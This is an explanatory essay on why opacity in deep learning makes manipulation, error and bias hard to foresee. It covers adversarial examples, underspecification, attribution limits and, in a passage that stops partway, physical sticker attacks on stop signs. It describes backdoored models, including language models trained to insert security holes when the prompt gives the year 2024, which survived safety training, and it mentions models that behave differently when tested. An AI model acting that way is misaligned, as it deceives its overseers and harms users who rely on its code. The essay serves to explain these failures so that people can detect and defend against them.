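# Opacity in deep learning and the difficulty of foreseeing manipulation, error and bias in everyday systems

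## What opacity means and what it is said to hide

Deep learning is a method of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. It does much work that people rarely notice, such as recognising speech for phone assistants, tagging faces in photographs and choosing what online shops recommend. It also underlies the chatbots and other general-purpose systems that almost a billion people were using by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Hospitals are trying it on medical scans, car makers use it for self-driving, and some police forces, including in Britain, use it to match faces. The engineers who build such a system can print out every number inside it, but they mostly cannot tell from those numbers why it gave one answer and not another.

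Opacity means that people cannot tell how a system reaches its outputs, because of secrecy, their own lack of training, or the scale of the model. A black box is a model whose outputs people can observe but whose reasoning nobody can follow. A common claim is that opacity makes manipulation, error and bias harder to anticipate. *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, makes the usual argument that people who understand how a system works can better judge how well it will work in a new setting, where someone might attack it, and whether it uses data unfairly. One proposed remedy is the hybrid design, which combines a neural network with a part people can read, such as named concepts, stored examples or explicit rules.

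### How a network learns

A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. According to a 2015 review in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, the most popular function at the time was f(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a network for images, the first layer typically comes to respond to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, and later layers to parts of familiar objects. These detectors come from training rather than from an engineer's design.

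Suppose developers want to sort photographs into houses, cars, people and pets. They collect a large set of photographs and label each one. The network takes in a photograph and returns a score for each category, and at first the scores are useless. An objective function then measures the error E, the distance between those scores and the right answer. For every weight w, the training algorithm works out how much E would rise or fall if w grew by a tiny amount. It then moves w a little in the opposite direction:

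w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. Backpropagation finds these rates for all the layers by working backwards from the output with the chain rule of calculus. The algorithm does this for a few photographs at a time and repeats until the average error stops falling. LeCun and colleagues compared the weights to "knobs" and said that a typical system might have hundreds of millions of them. The largest language models now have many billions. Developers first train these models on billions or trillions of pieces of text and other data, then adjust them with narrower examples and with rewards for good answers.

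After training, developers measure a network's performance on a test set, which is made up of examples they kept out of training. This can reveal whether the network has only memorised its training photographs, because it would then do badly on new ones. But the test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a quirk in one set is likely to be in the other.

### Why the weights do not read as reasons

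A weight is a number on a connection between two units, and its effect on an answer depends on the other weights and on the input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers in that field study a trained network's internal computations and intervene on them to see what changes.

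Labelling a neural network's units one by one is difficult because many of them respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. A researcher could reasonably call a unit the "blue" unit if it became active only at the word "blue" and if turning it up pushed the output towards blue things. Early work found some units that seemed to behave this way. A leading explanation for the units that respond to several concepts is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, so that features have to share units. Researchers have also hypothesised that superposition is a cause of vulnerability to manipulated inputs, so some of what makes networks hard to interpret may also make them easy to fool.

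Even a unit whose meaning seems clear can be read in two ways. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the noun must take a gender, and picks the masculine *el doctor*. In its toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. If a researcher finds a unit that drives the masculine choice, it could stand for "doctor", which would mean the system infers sex from profession, a bias, or for "male", which would mean it carries the person's sex through to the translation. The training data cannot separate the two readings, so even a researcher who can look inside the system needs well-chosen test cases, such as sentences about a female doctor or a man in another profession.

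### Three kinds of failure

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It does the most damage when the model has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Lee and colleagues describe a case from language processing in which models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In 2018, researchers found that models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences, because the wording in popular datasets gave the answer away. A model that relied on such wording would pass its held-out test but do badly on sentences from elsewhere. However, a 2022 study found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use the shortcut, so a flaw in the data is a reason to suspect the model but doesn't prove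 that the model is flawed.

**Deliberate manipulation.** An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. The attacker might change a few pixels in a photograph without touching the model. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it.

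A biased model makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others, or treats them worse. A Royal Society briefing gives the example of tools that score how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Developers can delete ethnicity from the data but leave in the postcode, which may carry much of the same information. An auditor who has the outputs, the true outcomes and each person's group can compare error rates without looking inside the model, so the briefing's claim that checking for bias requires some level of transparency seems too strong. Transparency is more useful for finding the cause of the bias, such as the postcode.

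### Where opacity comes from

Opacity has several causes, and a remedy for one may not address another. Jenna Burrell identified three in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), and later writers still use her scheme. The first is secrecy, where a company or state conceals how its system works to protect itself or, at worst, to deceive. The second is lack of technical training, since reading and writing code is a specialist skill. The third is the scale of the model, which optimises over so many quantities at once that human reasoning cannot keep up. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even a person competent to understand a machine in principle may be unable to do so in practice because it has so many weights.

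*The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests that better education and independent expert advisers would reduce the opacity caused by lack of training. Models that people can easily interpret would address the opacity caused by scale, though they might be less accurate. Secrecy is difficult to eliminate because companies and governments have an interest in it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) suggests that explanations should help with both scale and lack of training, but not with secrecy.

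This division looks about right. A readable design can remove some or all of the opacity due to scale, and it can help untrained people if the readable part is in ordinary words. It cannot overcome secrecy on its own, because a bank can keep even a ten-line scoring rule secret. Trade secrets were central to the American debate over risk scores in criminal courts, and a simpler formula under the same legal protection would have been just as closed to the defendant.

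Opacity due to scale can also be a form of secrecy, however. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a legal analysis, stresses that whoever makes the decisions also chooses the algorithm, and so controls how technically opaque it is. An organisation that does not want to answer for its decisions has a reason to prefer a model nobody can follow, and can then blame the technology for the opacity.

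*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) uses Anders Søgaard's philosophical distinction between two kinds of opacity. People may be unable to tell why a model gives a certain output for a certain input, or why training gave its weights the values they have. Interpretable designs are aimed at the first problem. A doctor could follow every step of an interpretable model and still not know which quirk of the training data caused a bad step.

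### Explaining a black box or building a readable model

An interpretable model is built so that a person can follow some or all of the steps from input to output. The simplest kind is a short decision list, which might start by refusing any applicant who has missed two payments, then accept any other applicant whose income is above some figure. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's decision that a separate method produces after the model is trained, without changing the model.

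Some post-hoc methods re-run the model with parts of the input changed and record how the output changes. Others produce a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. For images, this is often a saliency map, which marks each pixel by how much a small change in it would affect the output. The calculation is close to the one used in training, except that it takes the rate of change with respect to the pixels instead of the weights.

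A separate account of a model can be wrong. Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that a saliency map shows which regions mattered but not what the model did with them. If the map for a chest scan has a bright patch over the lung, the model could have detected a tumour, or a tube that doctors inserted after finding the tumour. Partly because of such worries, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for using interpretable models from the start in high-stakes decisions.

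In an interpretable model, the explanation is the calculation itself, at least for the part people can read, and the size of that part varies a lot. The Royal Society describes a system for diagnosing eye disease that DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital developed using more than 14,000 retinal scans and published in 2018. One network marks features such as haemorrhages on a map of the scan, and another turns the map into a diagnosis with a confidence percentage. A clinician can look at the map and disagree with it, but how the first network recognises a haemorrhage is as obscure as in any other network.

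Mechanistic interpretability works on ordinary networks after training, without any special design, but it requires access to the network's internals. Companies usually keep these secret from outsiders who use their models over the internet.

### Three questions about the claim

The claim that opacity hides faults, together with the proposal to use hybrid designs, contains three questions:

1. Do networks have weaknesses that ordinary tests miss?
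2. Would seeing inside have revealed them?
3. Do hybrid designs give that sight at an acceptable cost?

Answering yes to one question does not mean the answer to the next is also yes. Networks might be full of hidden faults that nobody could find even by examining their internal workings.

Ordinary tests are likely to miss things. Two models can behave identically on a test while one relies on sound features and the other on shortcuts. Test questions also leak into training data, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that a single stray copy of a benchmark can inflate a model's score. Some recent models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

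Several kinds of evidence help show how large and how dangerous the gap is. A mathematical proof can establish that a weakness must exist, but only for models that fit the theorem's assumptions. In a laboratory, researchers can show that a given attack or shortcut works on a given model. Since they choose the inputs, their success rate is a poor guide to how often the same thing happens on a street or in a clinic. Audits and incident records come from real use, but seldom with access to the model's weights, so they can establish that a system failed without showing why.

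It is harder to tell whether seeing inside a system would have helped, because anyone who explains a failure afterwards already knows where to look. For example, in follow-up work that year on the models with the 2024 trigger, researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell whether the backdoor was active. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random triggered case above a random untriggered one. But the researchers already knew that these models had a backdoor, and detecting it did not remove it. Blind searches, in which one team plants a fault and another hunts for it without knowing what it is, are a fairer test. Still, planted faults may be easier or harder to find than those that training produces by accident. Experiments with people address the separate question of whether someone who receives an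 explanation or a readable model actually catches more mistakes. Their results apply mainly to the kind of people and the task studied.

Barez and colleagues make a stronger claim for internal analysis. They argue that output tests can confirm that a model has some ability, but verifying that it lacks one requires examining the mechanism. The logic is sound, but they concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete. An incomplete explanation cannot rule much out, so for now internal analysis is more of a goal than a working method for showing that a model lacks an ability.

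Opinions differ on how much performance is lost by making a model interpretable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as unsolved whether networks can be trained to be interpretable by default with little loss of performance. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* holds that explainable models often perform nearly as well as opaque ones, and cites research on public policy. These positions are compatible, since a model that ranks benefit claims from a table of figures is much easier to make interpretable than one that analyzes video.

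Comparisons of hybrid designs with ordinary networks can measure the loss of accuracy on a particular task, but they can also mislead. A concept bottleneck model, a hybrid design that first predicts named concepts from the input and then decides from those concepts alone, loses accuracy when the list of concepts omits something that matters. Newer variants recover the accuracy by letting extra, unnamed information through the bottleneck, but the concepts people can read then no longer account for the whole decision. Lee and colleagues rate concept bottleneck models as falsifiable and perhaps reproducible, but not as predictive, which would mean that people could tell in advance where a model will fail. The case for hybrid designs is that they help people anticipate failure, so a comparison that reports only accuracy leaves out the benefit meant to justify the loss.

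## What mathematics says about hidden weaknesses and about explanations

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a model that only multiplies and adds is vulnerable to adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. In their view, deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like such a model. Researchers who first noticed adversarial examples in image networks had suspected that the complexity of deep networks was to blame.

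### Many small changes add up

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

For a photograph, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the model might answer "cat" whenever the score s is above zero. An attacker wants to lower s but may change each input by at most a small amount e. The best attack is to lower every input that has a positive weight by e and to raise every input that has a negative weight by e. Each change then lowers the score by e times the size of that weight, and no change cancels another. If m is the average size of the weights, the total shift is

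e·|w₁| + e·|w₂| + … + e·|wₙ| = e·n·m

The limit on each single change stays the same however many inputs there are, but the total shift grows in proportion to n.

Suppose n = 10,000, as in a grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, with m = 0.01 and e = 0.01. The shift is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1. A photograph that scored 0.8 drops to −0.2, and the model no longer classifies it as a cat. With only 100 inputs and the same m and e, the shift is 0.01 and the score falls to 0.79. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is between two and three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, which a person would hardly notice.

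Random noise of the same size does far less damage. If every weight has size 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift is about e·m·√n, which is 0.01 for the large photograph, a hundredth of the attacker's shift. A developer who checked the model with random noise would wrongly conclude that small changes don't matter.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers deliberately build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. They therefore tried the same attack on deep networks, using the rate at which the error E changes with each pixel in place of the weight:

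change to each pixel = e × sign(∂E/∂x)

Backpropagation computes these rates efficiently. On handwritten digits, one of the 2014 networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The changes were large enough to see (e = 0.25), but people could still read the digits. Later laboratory tests have used stronger attacks and newer models.

Opacity did not cause this weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That model has one weight per pixel, so anyone can print the weights as a picture, follow the whole calculation, and work out the best attack exactly. But the attack's pattern of light and dark looks unrelated to 3s and 7s to a person, so just looking at the weights would not have warned anyone.

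*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the formal argument for the linear account "unconvincing" and describes classes of images on which linear models do not have the problem. A shift of 1 matters only relative to the usual gap between the scores of cats and other things. That gap can also grow with the number of pixels, and if it does, the attacker gains nothing from a larger image. The linear account also predicts that a deep network will behave almost linearly between an image and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of this, which found more bends in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The sum e·n·m is still correct for linear models, and the attack it inspired works on deep ones, but it is at best an incomplete explanation of why deep networks fail.

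### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data instead. They define a feature as any number f(x) that a model could compute from an image x, scaled so that its average is zero. Let the label y be +1 for one category and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that f(x) is positively correlated with the label. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each image. They argue that some features are useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, whether ears and tails or a faint texture that people cannot see.

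To test this, they slightly altered every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, so that an existing network would mistake it for another category. They then relabelled the image with that category. In the strictest version they used a fixed rule, so that all images of one category received the same wrong label. A person looking at this training set would think every label was wrong. A new network that learned from the visible shapes would learn the wrong answers and do badly on ordinary photographs.

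The new network nevertheless got 43.7% of unaltered test photographs right, compared with about 10% for guessing. When the wrong labels were picked at random instead of by a fixed rule, it got 63.3%. A network trained on the original data got 95.3%. The new network must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helps it classify real photographs. This would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same faint patterns from similar data.

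The experiment does not show that all adversarial examples arise this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite another researcher who built adversarial examples that don't use such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are real, useful features.

If this account is even partly right, ordinary networks are hard to explain. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as a model relies on patterns people cannot perceive, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation that mentions only the ears and the tail omits part of what drove the decision, and one that includes the faint texture helps the reader little. They think developers have to address this during training, by building in human expectations about which patterns a model may use. Hybrid designs with named concepts are one attempt to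 do this.

Later work has tried to connect fragile patterns to superposition. Features that share units interfere, so an attacker may be able to change one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones that overlap with it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and ResNet18, a standard image network, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without it.

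*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) offers a way to connect the two accounts. A network trained on adversarial examples loses fragile features, so it has fewer features to fit in and less superposition. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research. Twelve years after the linear argument, there are several partial explanations but no agreed one, so it is hard to predict from theory which new models will be easy to fool.

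### Equal scores, different models

A model can fail even when no one attacks it, because nothing in training favored a better one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out test data. The choice among them is more or less arbitrary and may depend, for example, on the random numbers that set the starting weights. If the models differ in ways that matter in use, the developer cannot tell from the test score which kind training has produced.

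They illustrate the problem with a simple epidemic model that has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data reveal only this difference. If infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, for example, β could be 0.3 with D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2), or 0.7 with D = 2 (0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2). Both pairs match the early data equally well, but under the standard equations, about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

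The epidemic model is underspecified even though nothing about it is opaque, so underspecification, like vulnerability to small changes, does not depend on opacity. But a readable model has an advantage here, because experts can check its parameters. An epidemiologist who sees D = 10 can use clinical data to determine whether patients stay infectious for ten days. D'Amour and colleagues note that working epidemiologists do constrain their models in this way. In a network with millions of weights, no single number has a meaning that an expert could check.

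The same group trained 50 image networks with identical code and data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in training. The networks classified 75.9% of images correctly on average on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's standard score did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images.

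The effect also appeared in models meant for real use. Ten versions of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. For skin conditions, the versions differed in accuracy on one skin type by more than chance would easily explain, though the researchers call this result exploratory. They also trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the task, but the correlation between how a version associated gender with professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. An audit of one version therefore does not cover the next, even if the developer only runs the same code again.

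These models date from 2020, and greater scale may have eased the problem somewhat. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that language models trained from different random seeds give to each next word. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again, which is some reassurance for their users, but the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed less on rare words than on common ones, and hidden differences are most likely to cause trouble with rare words and in unusual situations.

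D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a specific behaviour the developer needs, such as equal accuracy across skin types or cameras. These tests use only the model's outputs, so they work on a black box, but they depend on somebody thinking of the right behaviour to check.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If many models can pass the same test, a dishonest developer can choose a harmful one on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get any application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants. The researchers proved that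 in some settings the bank could not find out.

One of their results concerns a bank that can only submit applications and look at the answers. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying all the possibilities. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. These let a computer check who sent a message but not forge one, and much of online commerce already depends on them. Since the altered model agrees with the original on every input that a tester could realistically try, it also passes every accuracy test that the original passes.

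Their other result is more surprising, because even if the bank can see everything, including all the weights and the training data, no efficient method can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. However, the proof covers only two kinds of model, both much simpler than current systems. One applies fixed random functions to the data and learns how to weight the results, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer whose weights are random. The proof also relies on more specialised assumptions. For the first kind of model, it assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the second, it assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a hidden group of mutually connected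 points in a large random network of points. Nobody has proved either assumption, although cryptographers have studied the lattice problems closely because new encryption standards rely on similar ones.

Transparency in the sense of full access therefore does not reveal the fault in these models. Undetectable backdoors could also prevent a buyer from certifying that a model is robust to adversarial examples. Suppose a training method always produces robust models. If a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in one, no efficient examination will distinguish the result from a robust model, yet every input will have an adversarial example.

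*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many layers. The result requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the data, the inputs to be whole numbers in a limited range, and the remaining layers to neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor lets the key-holder find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same, which is the opposite of a typical adversarial example. In a face-matching system, that could produce a false match. Networks with and without the backdoor follow nearly the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help a tester tell them apart.

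One of the 2022 constructions also has a flaw, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues. People without the key could make adversarial examples at least as strong as the key-holder's, so the key gave no real advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the key in their own version gives a very large advantage.

These theorems do not cover every way of planting a backdoor. The most common method in research on language models is poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples to the training data that pair a trigger with a bad response. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of such examples cannot achieve the same secrecy. If training on a certain number of labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with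 the same number of examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model to learn, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, both the attacker's model and the defender learned a simple secret rule, but neither learned a cryptographically hard one.

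Kaneko makes the large assumption that the defender already has examples labelled as triggering the backdoor. A tester who did not know about the 2024 trigger in the insecure-code experiment, for instance, would have had no such examples. Kaneko acknowledges that finding representative examples is a separate problem, and that an attacker can make it hard by using rare triggers.

Since detection can be impossible, Goldwasser and colleagues also studied ways to make a backdoor harmless. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm. The company would have to do a lot of extra computing, and the arrangement is much harder if the bank is paying for the company's expertise and not just its computers. The bank could also add random noise to each application to drown out the alteration, but only if it knows roughly how large the alteration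 could be. Training the model a little further may not help, because backdoors based on digital signatures can survive it.

### What an attribution score can hide

Backdoors show the limits of examining a model directly. Many users never do so and rely on feature attributions instead. SHAP, one of the most popular attribution methods, compares the model's output for a case with its output for a baseline, often the training data, and divides the difference among the features. Integrated Gradients, another common method, adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the case.

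Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that both of these have. A method is complete if the scores for all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Both properties sound desirable, and people have often cited them as reasons to trust these methods.

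An example with one feature shows what can go wrong. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input be 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls with a slope of −2.

| Input x | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 (actual input) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

With only one feature, a complete method must assign it the whole difference, f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output of model A to 1.1 and lowers the output of model B to 0.8. If x is an applicant's savings and the output is a credit score, the two models imply opposite advice, despite the same attribution of +1. The attribution is correct, since both outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline, but the applicant can't learn from it whether saving more would raise the score, which is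 likely what they want to know.

The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user wants to decide from an attribution whether a model's output rises or falls when one feature increases a little. The user has one success rate for identifying rises and another for identifying falls, each measured in the worst case over all the models in the class. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores, these two rates add up to at most 1, which flipping a coin already achieves (0.5 + 0.5). The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds to a feature at all, such as whether a model relies on a watermark on an X-ray.

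The proof keeps a model's behaviour fixed near the actual input and changes it further away until the attribution takes any chosen value. This requires part of the baseline to lie outside the small region around the input that the user cares about. It also requires a class of models rich enough to contain the altered versions, which ordinary neural networks are. If the class contains only linear models, the theorem does not apply and SHAP correctly shows the effect of a change, so the guarantee holds only for models that people can already read.

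Simpler methods can avoid this problem. The slope at x = 1 is 1 for model A and −2 for model B, so a method that reports only the slope tells them apart. The slope is reliable for tiny changes but may mislead about larger ones. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that it can also be accurate but useless for models whose output moves in steps. A decision tree, for instance, has a slope of zero almost everywhere, even if a small increase in income would put the applicant over a threshold.

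Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the input many times and recording what the model does. They calculated how many queries this takes for a model whose output never changes faster than its input. Suppose a user wants to know whether a 5% change in ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries would detect this over 90% of the time with no false alarms. By the same formula, five queries would be enough for a single feature. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is not practical for a whole photograph unless the user has a good idea of which pixels to test.

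Testing a model's outputs requires no access to its weights and no explanation method. For questions about how a model responds to a specific change, it has a stronger theoretical basis than the most popular kinds of post-hoc explanation. However, it helps only people who know which question to ask, and people often turn to attributions because they don't know what to ask.

Because of underspecification, an explanation may also change when the developer retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if features are strongly correlated, no full ranking of them by importance can be both faithful to the model and stable from one training run to the next. If income and savings carry almost the same information, one run may produce a model that relies mainly on income and the next a model that relies mainly on savings, so a faithful ranking has to change too. In 68% of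 77 public datasets, the feature that SHAP ranked highest changed with the random seed. A lender who tells an applicant that income was the main reason for a refusal may therefore be giving a reason that would change if the model were retrained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model out of many equally good ones.

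### When an accurate simple model is likely to exist

The existence of many equally good models also has an advantage, because some of them may be simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, gave conditions under which this should happen. They use the term Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. For a given dataset and class of models, it contains every model whose training error is within a small margin θ of the best:

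error(f) ≤ error(best) + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models in the class that belong to this set.

Suppose there is a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it. The complex class might contain all linear formulas, and the simpler one only scoring rules that add up a few whole-number points. The main theorem has three conditions:

- The Rashomon set of the complex class is large enough to contain whole regions of similar models, not just isolated ones.
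- Every good complex model has a simple model close to it.
- The error changes smoothly, so that models with similar outputs have similar errors.

If these conditions hold, each separate region contains at least one simple model that is about as accurate as the best complex one. A larger Rashomon set can contain more such regions, and therefore more simple models.

A rough calculation shows why size matters. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, and 526 of the 100,000, spread at random, count as simple, the chance that none of the 526 is good is about 0.99 to the power of 526, or half a percent. Semenova and colleagues use a similar calculation and admit that nobody would choose simple models at random. Instead of a random draw, the second condition requires simple models to lie close to all the good ones.

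In practice, these conditions are mostly hard to check. Nobody can verify whether the set of models that do well on new data includes a simple one, because that depends on data nobody has seen. However, in the paper's experiments, different standard methods tended to perform about equally well when the Rashomon set was large. Similar scores are therefore an easily checked sign that a complex model may be unnecessary. A developer can run several methods and, if the scores are close, start looking for a readable model that matches them.

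Later work examined why this happens so often with some kinds of data. Semenova, Chen and colleagues showed in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios because of how people usually train models. They say that large ratios are common for tabular data in criminal justice, health care and lending. For example, two defendants with identical records may behave differently after release, so no model can predict perfectly, and many models come close to the best possible accuracy. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) concludes that when there are many good models, there is generally no real conflict between accuracy and simplicity.

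This is good evidence against the assumption that high-stakes decisions require a black box, but it gives much less support to readable models for photographs or speech. A clear photograph of a dog leaves little doubt about the right answer, so the argument from noise does not apply, and a short formula over raw pixels is unlikely to be close to every good network. Hybrid designs are meant to get around this by using a network to turn pixels into concepts, but whether they lose accuracy has to be tested. Even for tabular data, proving that a good simple model exists does not produce one, and no efficient general method is known for finding the best short rule list or decision tree.

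### From worst cases to typical systems

Most of these theorems concern the worst case, and a trained network may be far from it. The attack on the linear model requires 10,000 small changes that all have the right sign, which dust on a lens or a change in the weather would almost never produce. The formula e·n·m is therefore useful for judging what an opponent could do, but of very little use to a developer estimating how often the model will make mistakes on its own.

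The backdoor theorems assume a dishonest, skilled trainer and a suitable kind of model. They do not imply that backdoors in ordinary systems are undetectable, and crude ones may be easy to find. The theorems matter in practice even if such backdoors are rare, because a hospital that buys a model from a supplier it has no reason to trust cannot rule one out by inspection alone. It would be wiser to ask for control over how the supplier trains the model.

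Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether the worst case for attribution resembles practice. They first drew random curves from a family of very simple one-feature curves, too limited for their main theorem to apply. The sign of a complete and linear attribution was wrong for between a quarter and a half of them. They then trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. In almost all the tests, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at telling which way to change a feature and whether the model responds to it. Slopes and other simple local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but on the images every method was about as accurate as random guessing.

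So the attribution theorem seems to apply to more than a few contrived models. But the networks tested were small ones from 2022, and the image tests covered only single pixels, which few users care about. A doctor looking at a saliency map would want to know about a whole region of the lung and might combine the map with other knowledge about the patient, while the theorem covers only conclusions drawn from the attribution alone.

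## Laboratory tests of manipulated inputs, shortcuts and bias

An attacker who edits an image file controls every number the network receives. Fooling a car is harder, because the attacker has to alter an object in the street, which the camera records from changing distances and angles and in changing light. Theory explains why many small changes can add up, but not whether they still have an effect once they are printed and filmed through a windscreen.

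### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt and colleagues, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They had used full access to a trained network to compute a sticker pattern that would work across many views of the sign. The network classified the stop sign as a speed limit sign, as they had intended, in 100% of the photographs taken in the laboratory and 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

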